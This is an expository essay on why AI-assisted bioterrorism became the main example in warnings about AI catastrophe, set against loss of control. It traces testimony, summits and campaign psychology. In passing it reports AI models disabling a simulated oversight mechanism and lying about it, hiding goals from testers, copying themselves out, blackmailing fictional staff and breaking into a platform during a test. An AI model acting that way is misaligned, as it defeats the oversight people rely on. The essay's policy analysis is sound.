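# Biological weapons and pandemics as the main example in warnings about catastrophic AI

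## How biological attack became the standard example of AI catastrophe

Since 2023, many people who want restrictions on the most advanced artificial intelligence have explained the danger with the example of an AI system that helps someone start a pandemic. The head of an AI company gave this example to the US Senate, a British prime minister put chemical and biological weapons first in his list of dangers, and AI companies have included the example in the rules for their own models. Most of this goes back to a 22-word text and a few months in 2023.

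The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signers hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and they name pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. The third, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not, and neither did Meta's other leaders. A few signers came from arms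 control, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The Center said that experts found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI, and it hoped a short statement would open up the discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge", so that each worried expert would know how many others worried too. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. He kept it short so that people who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies could all sign it, and because a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

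DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the brief statement did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, sceptics called the talk of doom a distraction from bias and job losses, and said it was useful to companies that profit when the public overrates their products. Defenders of the statement now had to explain how AI could kill people on the scale it warned of.

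### Misuse, loss of control and the rules each would need

Explanations of how AI could cause a catastrophe fall into two broad groups, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In loss of control, AI systems cause harm by acting against their developers' or users' intentions, and nobody can stop them.

In the misuse example, a man wants to spread a disease but lacks the training, and a chatbot gives him the knowledge he is missing. The story already has a motive, a weapon and victims, so the only thing left to argue is whether the chatbot is capable enough to help him.

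In one loss-of-control scenario, a company puts an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, in charge of its computers. The agent has picked up a goal in training that nobody intended. It conceals the goal while engineers test it and copies itself to outside machines before they can shut it down. This scenario doesn't explain how anybody dies. Researchers have seen parts of it in laboratories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes a model that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told it to reach a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what it had done. But the report also lists three conditions that must all hold before control is lost: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. It calls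 the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

People can easily imagine a runaway machine, but they lack a sequence of steps to explain how it would happen. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said in July 2023 that his constituents were riveted by "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control". The AI company xAI has a risk policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, that names five critical steps for biological and chemical weapons. The company filters conversations that touch on those steps. By contrast, xAI describes loss of control as among the "most salient" AI risks in the public mind but calls its exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

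Experts have not settled what "loss of control" covers either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found no common one. A bill by Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley counts a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers", which could include a misbehaving customer-service bot. Stix and colleagues' most severe category, strict loss of control, covers events up to and including human extinction. They fear that false alarms will lead policymakers to see the whole subject as "remote, impalpable, and speculative". In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* quoted a policy practitioner who called loss of control "poorly defined to date".

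The public has since heard much more about extinction. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described an online panic that September, centred on a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. People were alarmed by researchers' odds of catastrophe, which were 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, but these figures gave them no picture of what would happen.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier limits are rules that restrict the training, capability or release of those models, whereas a law against using a chatbot to plan an attack would be a rule on use. The distinction matters because misuse can seem to call only for rules on use, while a system that might escape its makers' control is dangerous before any customer uses it. The best-known early proposal for frontier limits came in March 2023, when more than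 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models.

### From a comparison to a mechanism

In the statement itself, the signers claim that extinction from AI should be taken as seriously as pandemics, but they make no claim about disease. Hendrycks made a similar comparison in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), using pandemics as a lesson in foresight and noting that they "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". In the same release, he listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks, separately from the possibility that future AIs might threaten human existence.

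When a reporter asked how it would happen, Hendrycks wrote to CBS News that there were "numerous pathways", the first being that malicious actors could use AI to design bioweapons "more lethal than natural pandemics". His next example was malicious actors releasing a rogue AI on purpose. The statement had used pandemics as a comparison for AI, but coverage of it was already presenting a pandemic as a disaster that AI might cause.

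Within weeks the Center for AI Safety had put this into a longer paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which sorts the dangers into four categories and puts malicious use first. The Center's online summary begins that category with engineered pathogens and leaves "rogue AIs" for last, after competition between developers and accidents inside organisations. Besides punishing malicious users, the Center wants limits on frontier models, and it justifies them by the biological threat. It wants developers to remove biological capabilities from general-purpose models, restrict access to dangerous ones, and prove that the risk is minimal before they publish a model for anyone to download.

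The mechanism was not new. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had argued that AI could raise the danger of human extinction without ever becoming superintelligent, by making other catastrophes likelier or harder to handle. They gave three routes to a worse pandemic. Social media algorithms spread misinformation, and a misinformed public resists masks, quarantine and vaccines. Powerful AI might make it easier for "malevolent actors" to obtain the means of engineering a pathogen. And rivalry between states, which an AI arms race would sharpen, might tempt some of them into bioweapons, against which the world has only a poorly funded treaty. (The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's.)

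Of the three routes, they called only the malevolent-actor one "admittedly speculative", and they supported it largely by analogy with AI's success at predicting how proteins fold. The misinformation route had the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence. Yet politicians and companies took up the speculative route in 2023. One likely reason is that it has a villain, and listeners need to believe only in a better version of a chatbot already in use. A story about misinformation also directs blame at social media companies, which were mostly not the subject of warnings about frontier AI.

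### Amodei's testimony, July 2023

On 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the statement, Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei 2023) grouped the risks by when they would arise. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present. Medium-term risks, two to three years away, would come from people misusing systems that had become much better at science and engineering, above all in biology. Long-term risks would come from autonomous systems that humans might fail to control.

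He spent most of his time on the middle group. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether its models could supply knowledge that a would-be attacker cannot get from Google or textbooks. He reported that existing systems did so "incompletely and unreliably". But he said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless developers added safeguards, which would enable more people to carry out a large-scale attack. He described the findings only in general terms and offered senators a private briefing, so the public had to take the study largely on trust.

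The period covered by Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. During that period, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding is weaker than what Amodei had projected.

Amodei asked Congress for three things. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the finished models on company servers. The second was a testing and auditing regime that would require new models to pass safety tests before release, with biology and other national security risks as the top priority. The third was funding for the science of testing, which he thought immature. The tests he had in mind could also measure whether a system was able to escape control. In his written testimony, he said that given how hard AI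 is to control, strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome", but he did not mention the slowdown in his opening remarks at the hearing.

He also explained why he led with biology. Long-term risks were "abstract and distant", which made them hard for policymakers to approach, and Anthropic thought it might be best to tackle them "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". The strategy was to build tests and institutions for a danger senators could grasp, so that the same tests and institutions would be ready for the long-term risks.

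Biology dominated the reception of the hearing, as in the widely circulated Reuters story *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), but two of the three witnesses had put more emphasis on loss of control. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Bengio asked for research on defences against "rogue AIs". The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would one day take control, and compared humanity's response to an out-of-office reply. He wanted a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. Blumenthal combined the two dangers, describing his constituents' nightmares of an out-of-control device that might create "pandemic-grade viruses", whether by somebody's design or by mistake.

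### The Bletchley summit

Governments took up the issue that autumn. Only months before the statement, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, as the Center for AI Safety recalled in its June newsletter. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had responded to the statement by saying the British government was "looking very carefully at this", and he invited other governments and the main AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

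A week beforehand, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons, which AI could make easier to build. He then said that terrorists could use AI to spread fear and criminals could use it for fraud and cyberattacks. Loss of control came last, for "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the statement on extinction in full, then told his audience that this was not something to lose sleep over. Although this was one of the gravest warnings about AI that any head of government had yet given, he proposed no limit on frontier models. He instead announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models, and promised "not to rush to regulate".

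At the US embassy in London on the summit's opening day, Vice President Kamala Harris named AI-enabled cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions", and said people often call these the "existential threats of AI" (Harris 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Researchers who use the phrase usually mean loss of control, or at least include it, but Harris did not mention it. She then described threats that feel existential to the person affected: an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also announced an American AI Safety Institute.

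The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was more even-handed. It located the serious risks at the "frontier" of AI and named "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" side by side, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it along with the European Union. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that governments and companies would work together to test models before release. This testing was the summit's practical result, but it depended on cooperation, and no one had the power to stop a model that failed.

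### Who uses the example, and what for

The example has kept its place partly because several groups want different things from it.

Safety institutes want access to models before release, and the risk of biological attack gives them a reason why a state should have it. Sunak argued that only governments can properly assess national security risks, and a government has a stronger case for asking a company about weapons than about a machine's hidden goals.

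Biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent and contain outbreaks of every origin, wanted checks on orders for custom DNA, earlier detection of new pathogens, and a stronger biological weapons treaty long before chatbots. AI has brought their field new attention and allies. Much of what they want would reduce the danger without restricting any AI model, so they can cite biological attack as an example of AI catastrophe without supporting limits on frontier models.

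The companies' motives are mixed. Amodei asked for tests that would bind his competitors as well as Anthropic, and he warned that bad actors might repurpose open-source models, which Anthropic does not make. The example also suits companies because it comes with a fix, whereas nobody has a comparable fix for a system with goals of its own. A developer can train a model to refuse certain questions and filter the conversations of people who keep asking, as Anthropic and xAI both did, and continue building larger models.

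The example is useful to politicians because both parties recognise biological attack as a matter of national security, and politicians can use it to support different programmes. Blumenthal wanted a new agency and licences for high-risk developers. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on safety while staying friendly to business. Hawley, the senior Republican at the hearing, shared the alarm, but "the true nightmare" for him was a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI. Campaigners such as the Center for AI Safety want the most from the example, since they hope it will persuade people worried about a bioterrorist with a chatbot to support limits on the technology as a whole.

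There are two rival claims about the effect of using biological attack as the main example of AI catastrophe. One is that it built support for limits on frontier AI. On this view Amodei's plan worked, because a harm that people understood won acceptance for tests, thresholds and restrictions on release, which can now also be used against loss of control. The other claim is that the example narrowed the debate to misuse. Once "existential threat" means a terrorist with a chatbot, as it did in Harris's speech, the obvious remedy is to block the terrorist, and a company that does this well may train whatever models it likes. Both claims could be partly true, since a law could pass because people fear a pandemic and still not address loss of control.

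## Victims, causes and culprits: what makes a harm easy to campaign on

Both claims assume that the biological example is easier to campaign on than loss of control. Research on political campaigns and charitable giving helps explain why that might be so, but gives little support to the popular idea that the example works by giving AI risk a human face.

### Bodily harm and a short chain of causes

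In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied why some international campaigns succeed. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, in *Building and Sustaining the Ecosystem of Transnational Advocacy*, call the book's framework "a foundational reference point". Keck and Sikkink found that networks of activists who share values and pass information across borders did best on two kinds of issue. One was bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short, clear chain of causes led to somebody responsible. The other was the denial of legal equality, as in slavery or the exclusion of women from voting.

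They drew this from three modern campaigns, over human rights in Latin America, the destruction of tropical forests, and violence against women. They also studied older ones: the Anglo-American movement against slavery, the international campaign for women's suffrage, the effort by missionaries and Chinese reformers to end footbinding, and a failed missionary campaign against female circumcision in colonial Kenya. The Kenyan campaign failed partly because many Kikuyu saw the practice as a rite of passage, while the missionaries saw it as an injury.

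The length of the causal chain mattered too. Activists persuaded people that the World Bank was responsible for the damage from projects it paid for directly. They had much more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for food riots, because the chain from a confidential loan negotiation to a riot was long and hard to see. Campaigners could sometimes make an issue easier to campaign on by reframing it. The forest campaigns with the greatest effect abroad were those that linked the forests to the people living in them.

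Keck and Sikkink generalised from a handful of campaigns they had picked, so their criteria are closer to a well-informed rule of thumb than to a tested law. The criteria are also hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because the harm in all of those campaigns was already happening. Abolitionists could fill *American Slavery As It Is* (1839) with witness testimony and cuttings from Southern newspapers, but nobody can testify about a pandemic that hasn't occurred.

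### One child against millions

Charities have long believed that a poster of one child raises more money than a figure in the millions. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to respond more to one particular person in need than to a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran its best-known test in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali at risk of starvation. Others gave figures on hunger, such as the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food aid. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the figures.

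Half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson about the effect. Among them, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures barely changed, at $1.26. In a later experiment with 159 people, a letter with both Rokia and the figures raised $1.43, compared with $2.38 for Rokia alone. If politics worked the same way, a campaigner who described one victim and then added that millions could die would weaken the appeal.

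Rokia's letter differed from the other in several ways at once, with a face, a name and only one person in it. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) had tried to isolate the effect of identifying the victim. They raised money to house a family through the charity Habitat for Humanity. They told some people that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would do so later, but told neither group anything about who they were. People gave more when the charity had already chosen.

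Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. FORRT's open-science atlas of replications, in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and classes it as a failure, with an effect of 0.000. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, had argued that the effect was largely limited to single victims, but a rerun of one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans found that neither the children's pictures nor their number changed what people offered to give. Pooling 41 comparisons from the literature gives an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving. Maier and colleagues found signs that journals had preferred positive results, and adjusting for this reduced the correlation to 0.002.

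Results from outside the laboratory don't support the effect either. Meier found in *Compassion for all* that appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe raised more money when they seemed to concern more people. In *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, Lake (2026) reported on a review by researchers at VU Amsterdam. They concluded that the effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows its results.

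Named victims can still be useful in politics. The experiments measured gifts of a few dollars, whereas a bereaved parent can testify before a committee, give interviews and sue. But an argument that the biological example succeeds through the identifiable victim effect relies on a poorly supported finding, whether or not the example has such victims.

### What comes to mind easily

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name *availability heuristic* to the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment from their paper *Availability* (1973), people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of the 99 listeners wrongly thought the sex with the famous names had more names on the list.

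People can't remember an event that hasn't happened, but how easily they can picture it seems to matter in a similar way. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students that an invented disease was spreading on their campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. Asking people to picture something vague may make it seem less likely than not mentioning it.

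Since COVID-19, a pandemic is about as easy to picture as any disaster. Loss of control over AI is harder to compare, because the science fiction that Blumenthal's constituents had in mind has given it a familiar image too. Amodei titled his own discussion of it "I'm sorry, Dave", the murderous computer's reply to an astronaut's order in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A listener who thinks of that film may find a rogue machine easy to imagine but still regard it as fiction. This is a guess about audiences that only tests of real messages can check.

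### Amodei's bioterrorism passage

That heading comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay published in January 2026. Its section on misuse contains a complete version of the biological example, covering who is harmed, who causes the harm, by what steps, and what could stop it.

Amodei expects that a major attack could cause casualties "potentially in the millions or more", but he does not say who or where the victims would be.

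The culprit gets much more attention. Amodei reasons that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person rarely has both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline, but an AI model could give him the skill. Amodei also includes ideological terrorists as possible culprits, since they are willing to work on an attack for a long time, as the 9/11 hijackers did.

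In this scenario, a loner rents access to a powerful model. Over weeks or months, it guides him through making a biological weapon and helps him when something goes wrong, as technical support would. He releases the disease, which spreads by itself, while governments have to detect it and organise treatment for huge numbers of people.

Amodei cites real attackers as evidence: Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001; the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. All were unusually capable, and none used a contagious disease. These cases are good evidence that able people with such motives are rare. But none involved an unskilled person succeeding with help, which is the step the warning depends on.

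Amodei writes that the best objection to his warning is that the people AI would help most may not want to carry out a biological attack. The disease could infect them, it is hard to aim, and the work would take months of patience, which such people tend to lack. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible, but argues that over several years, with millions of potential users, it would only have to happen once.

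An attack could be stopped at several points. The first is the AI company's own refusals and filters. The filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and a rival could save that money by leaving them out, so Amodei wants laws as well. He also supports compulsory checks on orders for custom-made DNA, and better detection, air cleaning and vaccines, though he expects less from defence once a disease is spreading. Fortune (2026) read the essay as partly a marketing message, noting how often Amodei credits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document of principles for its model, with reducing the risks he describes.

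### Loss of control, told by the same author

Amodei's section on loss of control, which he calls "autonomy risks", comes before the one on bioterrorism. He wrote both for the same readers, so most of the difference between the two stories comes from the harms themselves.

In this scenario, a model comes out of training with a flaw in its character. It may have absorbed too many stories about machines that rebel. It may conclude that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. Its developers don't notice, perhaps because the model can tell when it is being tested, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes could, and behaves well then. Once it is far more capable, it acts on the flaw. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," Amodei writes.

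| | Biological attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Strangers, possibly millions, who fall ill and die | Perhaps all of humanity, in no particular way |
| Who does it | A loner or terrorist with a motive but no training | A model with a flaw that nobody intended |
| By what steps | He rents a model; it guides him for weeks or months; he releases a disease; it spreads faster than governments respond | Training leaves a flaw; tests miss it; the model grows more capable and acts on it; how it overpowers people stays open |
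| What could stop it | Refusals and filters, laws that make companies keep them, checks on DNA orders, detection and vaccines | Better training of the model's character, tools for looking inside it, monitoring, disclosure laws |
| What had happened by January 2026 | Attacks by skilled people without AI; no biological attack using a chatbot | Models that deceived testers and blackmailed fictional employees in experiments |

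As with the agent that copies itself to outside machines, the right-hand column doesn't explain how a model going wrong would lead to deaths. Amodei mentions that a model could take over robots or get people to act on its behalf, but he doesn't elaborate, because he thinks tidy stories about how AI will behave usually turn out wrong and doesn't want his case for the danger to depend on one. That reasoning is defensible, but it leaves a campaigner without an answer when a listener asks how the deaths would happen. Writers who do give an explanation sometimes borrow from the left-hand column. *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, and in one of them AI systems kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases.

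Amodei opens the misuse section by asking readers to suppose that the autonomy problem has been solved, so that models do what people want. In this scenario the evil intent is entirely human, and most people already believe that some humans would use AI to do harm.

The two stories also lead him to ask lawmakers for different things. On loss of control, he wants companies to disclose their tests and practices, with more specific rules to follow if more specific evidence appears. On bioweapons, he thinks the time for "targeted legislation may be approaching soon", because companies are learning what it is reasonable to require of them. When the steps to a harm are known, legislators can write specific requirements, which for bioweapons would presumably include the filters that Anthropic already runs.

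### The missing victims

AI risk lacks identifiable victims, and the biological example doesn't supply them. The millions in Amodei's passage are a statistic. In the housing experiment, people gave more once the charity had chosen a family, but the victims of a future attack have not been determined. Small and Loewenstein also observe that people judge identified victims after the event and statistical ones before it, and that blame is clearer afterwards. By that account, a future pandemic is close to the hardest harm to campaign on.

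Campaigners can name some victims of biological attacks. The anthrax letters killed five people, the first of them Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Florida. But the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked in an Army laboratory and had no help from a chatbot, so his case is a better argument for watching laboratories than for watching AI companies. Millions of families can name someone who died of COVID-19, but no AI system caused that pandemic.

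The biological weapons example does have a culprit. He is a type and not a particular person, so he can't attract the kind of anger that, according to research cited by Small and colleagues, people feel towards an identified wrongdoer. But audiences recognise him from the news and already want to stop him. The example also involves bodily harm that nobody defends as a custom or a lifestyle, and an image that needs no explanation. These features fit Keck and Sikkink's criteria fairly well, while loss of control over AI has only weak versions of them.

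The short causal chain is a problem for campaigners because it ends at the terrorist, and nobody can lobby, boycott or shame a loner who hasn't yet done anything. Keck and Sikkink's activists aimed at governments and institutions that could change course. To reach such a target, a campaigner for limits on frontier models has to add a link from the terrorist to the company that rented him the model, and perhaps another to the decision to train a model that capable. At each link, the company can reply that it forbids this use and filters for it, and that he could have gone elsewhere.

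### Harms with names

Some harms that people blame on AI already have named victims. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who painted and took photographs, died by suicide in April 2026. In October the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center sued OpenAI on his behalf, alleging that ChatGPT drew him unprompted into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering, and that its safeguards were inadequate for a child. In a statement published by Tech Justice Law (2026), his father, Charbel, said that because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine".

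His case is one of 33 lawsuits that a San Francisco court is handling together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over her daughter's death, The Straits Times reported in *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).

These cases fit Keck and Sikkink's pattern much better than a future pandemic does. The harm has already happened, the victims are children, who are especially vulnerable, and parents can describe what they lost. The families trace the harm from the chatbot to the company that designed it, with no terrorist in between, so campaigners can direct their demands at an identifiable company and its chief executive.

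OpenAI disputes the last part of that chain. It argues in court that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety made it defective. The courts haven't yet settled what caused these deaths, and suicide seldom has a single cause. But a campaign can name the company and its decisions in the meantime, and it doesn't have to ask people to imagine a future harm.

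Campaigners against AI catastrophe can't simply cite these victims as examples of what they warn about. Nobody used ChatGPT as a weapon against Mathias Habib, so his death isn't misuse of the kind a bioterrorist with a chatbot would commit, and OpenAI could have switched the system off at any moment, so it isn't loss of control either. Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer in two related suits, did make the connection, calling the cases further evidence that "the AI arms race must be stopped". But the coordinated claims are about the design of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI had long since surpassed. A company could keep children off its chatbots, or redesign the chatbots to end such conversations, without training a less capable model.

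## What the memory of COVID-19 adds and what it costs

Nearly everyone remembers COVID-19, which makes a pandemic easy to picture even though nobody can name the victims of a future attack. According to Pew Research Center's *5 Years Later* (2025), three-quarters of American adults felt that COVID-19 had taken some toll on their lives, and Axios (2025) reported that 39% knew someone who had died of it. People also remember lockdowns, quarrels over masks and a dispute about where the virus came from. Advocates have used the memory of COVID-19 to support four separate arguments about AI, which call for different policies.

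### Four arguments from one pandemic

Some writers use COVID-19 only to indicate scale, as the Statement on AI Risk had earlier done with pandemics in general. *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, told readers in February that they were in the dismissive early phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid", by which he meant mainly the loss of office jobs. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), published on 30 August, Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, called COVID-19 "humanity's benchmark for global tech disasters". Neither man was claiming that AI would cause a disease, but Borelli's phrase assumes that technology caused the pandemic, which remains unsettled.

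Bill Gates used COVID-19 to introduce a warning about AI. In a January 2026 letter reported by Fortune (2026), he recalled his 2015 talk warning that the world was not ready for a pandemic. He then said that a non-government group designing a weapon with open-source AI tools was "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic". Gates was right about the lack of preparation, which gives his new warning some authority, though it is a different kind of claim. Anthropic's chief scientist had made the link more directly in 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. He said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".

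The third argument is about reacting too late. Shumer's essay begins, "Think back to February 2020." He reminds readers that anyone stockpiling toilet paper then seemed eccentric, and that about three weeks later the entire world had changed. The essay drew more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening*.

If 100 people have a virus and the number doubles every three days, about 12,800 have it after three weeks and about 102,400 after thirty days. Seven-eighths of the cases appear in the last nine days, so a government that waits for a large number of cases has little time left to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) discuss people's tendency to underestimate such growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. They cite research in which even educated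 people who knew about the bias showed it, and they think it makes scenarios of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic to most readers. The memory of March 2020 could help, because people who would ignore a graph have lived through a month that began normally and ended in lockdown.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. An epidemic grows by a known mechanism, since each infected person infects others. The nearest equivalent in AI would be systems that speed up work on their successors, but a curve of their capabilities wouldn't show when they became dangerous. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that the virus was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas markets, regulation and slow procurement all affect how AI spreads. His objection is good against a forecast about office jobs but weaker against a warning about terrorism, because terrorists don't go through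 procurement. John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, also rejected the comparison, although he recalled that people in the technology industry had understood early how fast a virus could spread. The example is also selective, because people remember February 2020 as a time when the alarm proved right, while few remember their mood in 2009, when the World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared.

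Shumer didn't ask for limits on AI either. He told readers to buy a $20 subscription, spend an hour a day experimenting and build up their savings. The most widely read version of the February 2020 comparison therefore supports adopting AI quickly, which is close to the opposite of what campaigners for limits on frontier AI want. Chilson and Frazier (2026) called the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible in a reply that reuses its title, *Something big is happening in AI*.

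Borelli's article makes a fourth argument, about risky research. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might become more dangerous. Borelli believes such work caused the pandemic, and he sees the same recklessness in AI companies. He wrote that AI had already had its own "lab leaks", citing a July 2026 incident in which two unreleased OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

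In this argument the company stands in for the laboratory and the model for the virus. No terrorist is involved, so the blame falls on the developer, and the danger is much closer to loss of control than to misuse. Of the four arguments, this one leads most directly to frontier limits. Borelli, who opposes stopping the industry's growth, still asked for compulsory reports of AI incidents, oversight of systems that companies use only internally, and eventually "speed limits" and brakes. The undated forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* points out a difficulty with the analogy, which is that researchers who never build systems with dangerous abilities cannot test their remedies before they need them.

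### Natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks

A pandemic can begin when a virus passes from an animal to a person, when one escapes from a laboratory, or when somebody releases one on purpose. Preventing spread from animals means watching farms, markets and wildlife. Preventing accidents means making laboratories safer and perhaps banning some experiments. Preventing attacks means finding people with bad intentions and keeping materials and help away from them. Most warnings about AI misuse concern attacks.

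Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?* reported in 2025 that American intelligence agencies consider both an infected animal and a laboratory incident plausible origins of COVID-19, and agree that nobody created the virus as a bioweapon. COVID-19 is therefore good evidence of how far a new virus can travel and how badly governments can respond, but not of whether a loner with a chatbot could start an outbreak. In an April 2026 workshop report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory noted the "near total absence" of military or terrorist use of biological agents and described specialists as having "a clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat".

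Advocates who don't distinguish natural pandemics from deliberate ones can mislead themselves as well as their listeners. People know that natural pandemics recur and that terrorists exist, so mentioning the two together makes a pandemic caused by an attack seem as likely as either, though none has happened. COVID-19's toll, more than 1.2 million deaths in the United States alone, is then mistaken for a forecast of what an attacker could do.

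The focus on attackers also draws attention away from accidents. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that his greatest worry was "an accidental release from a deliberate program". A former senior health official from the Trump administration told Axios that more laboratories were doing risky research than before, and thought AI would help people with limited experience attempt experiments with a better chance of success. Some of those people would mean well but make mistakes, and rules written to stop terrorists may not cover them.

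In a March 2025 YouGov survey, 66% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats thought it definitely or probably true that somebody had released the COVID-19 virus on purpose. Many listeners would therefore take a warning that AI could help cause "another COVID" as a warning about a second attack, while others would take it as a warning about bad luck. Politicians also blur the line between accidents and attacks. In his 2025 speech to the United Nations, President Trump moved from blaming reckless experiments for the pandemic to promising action on biological weapons.

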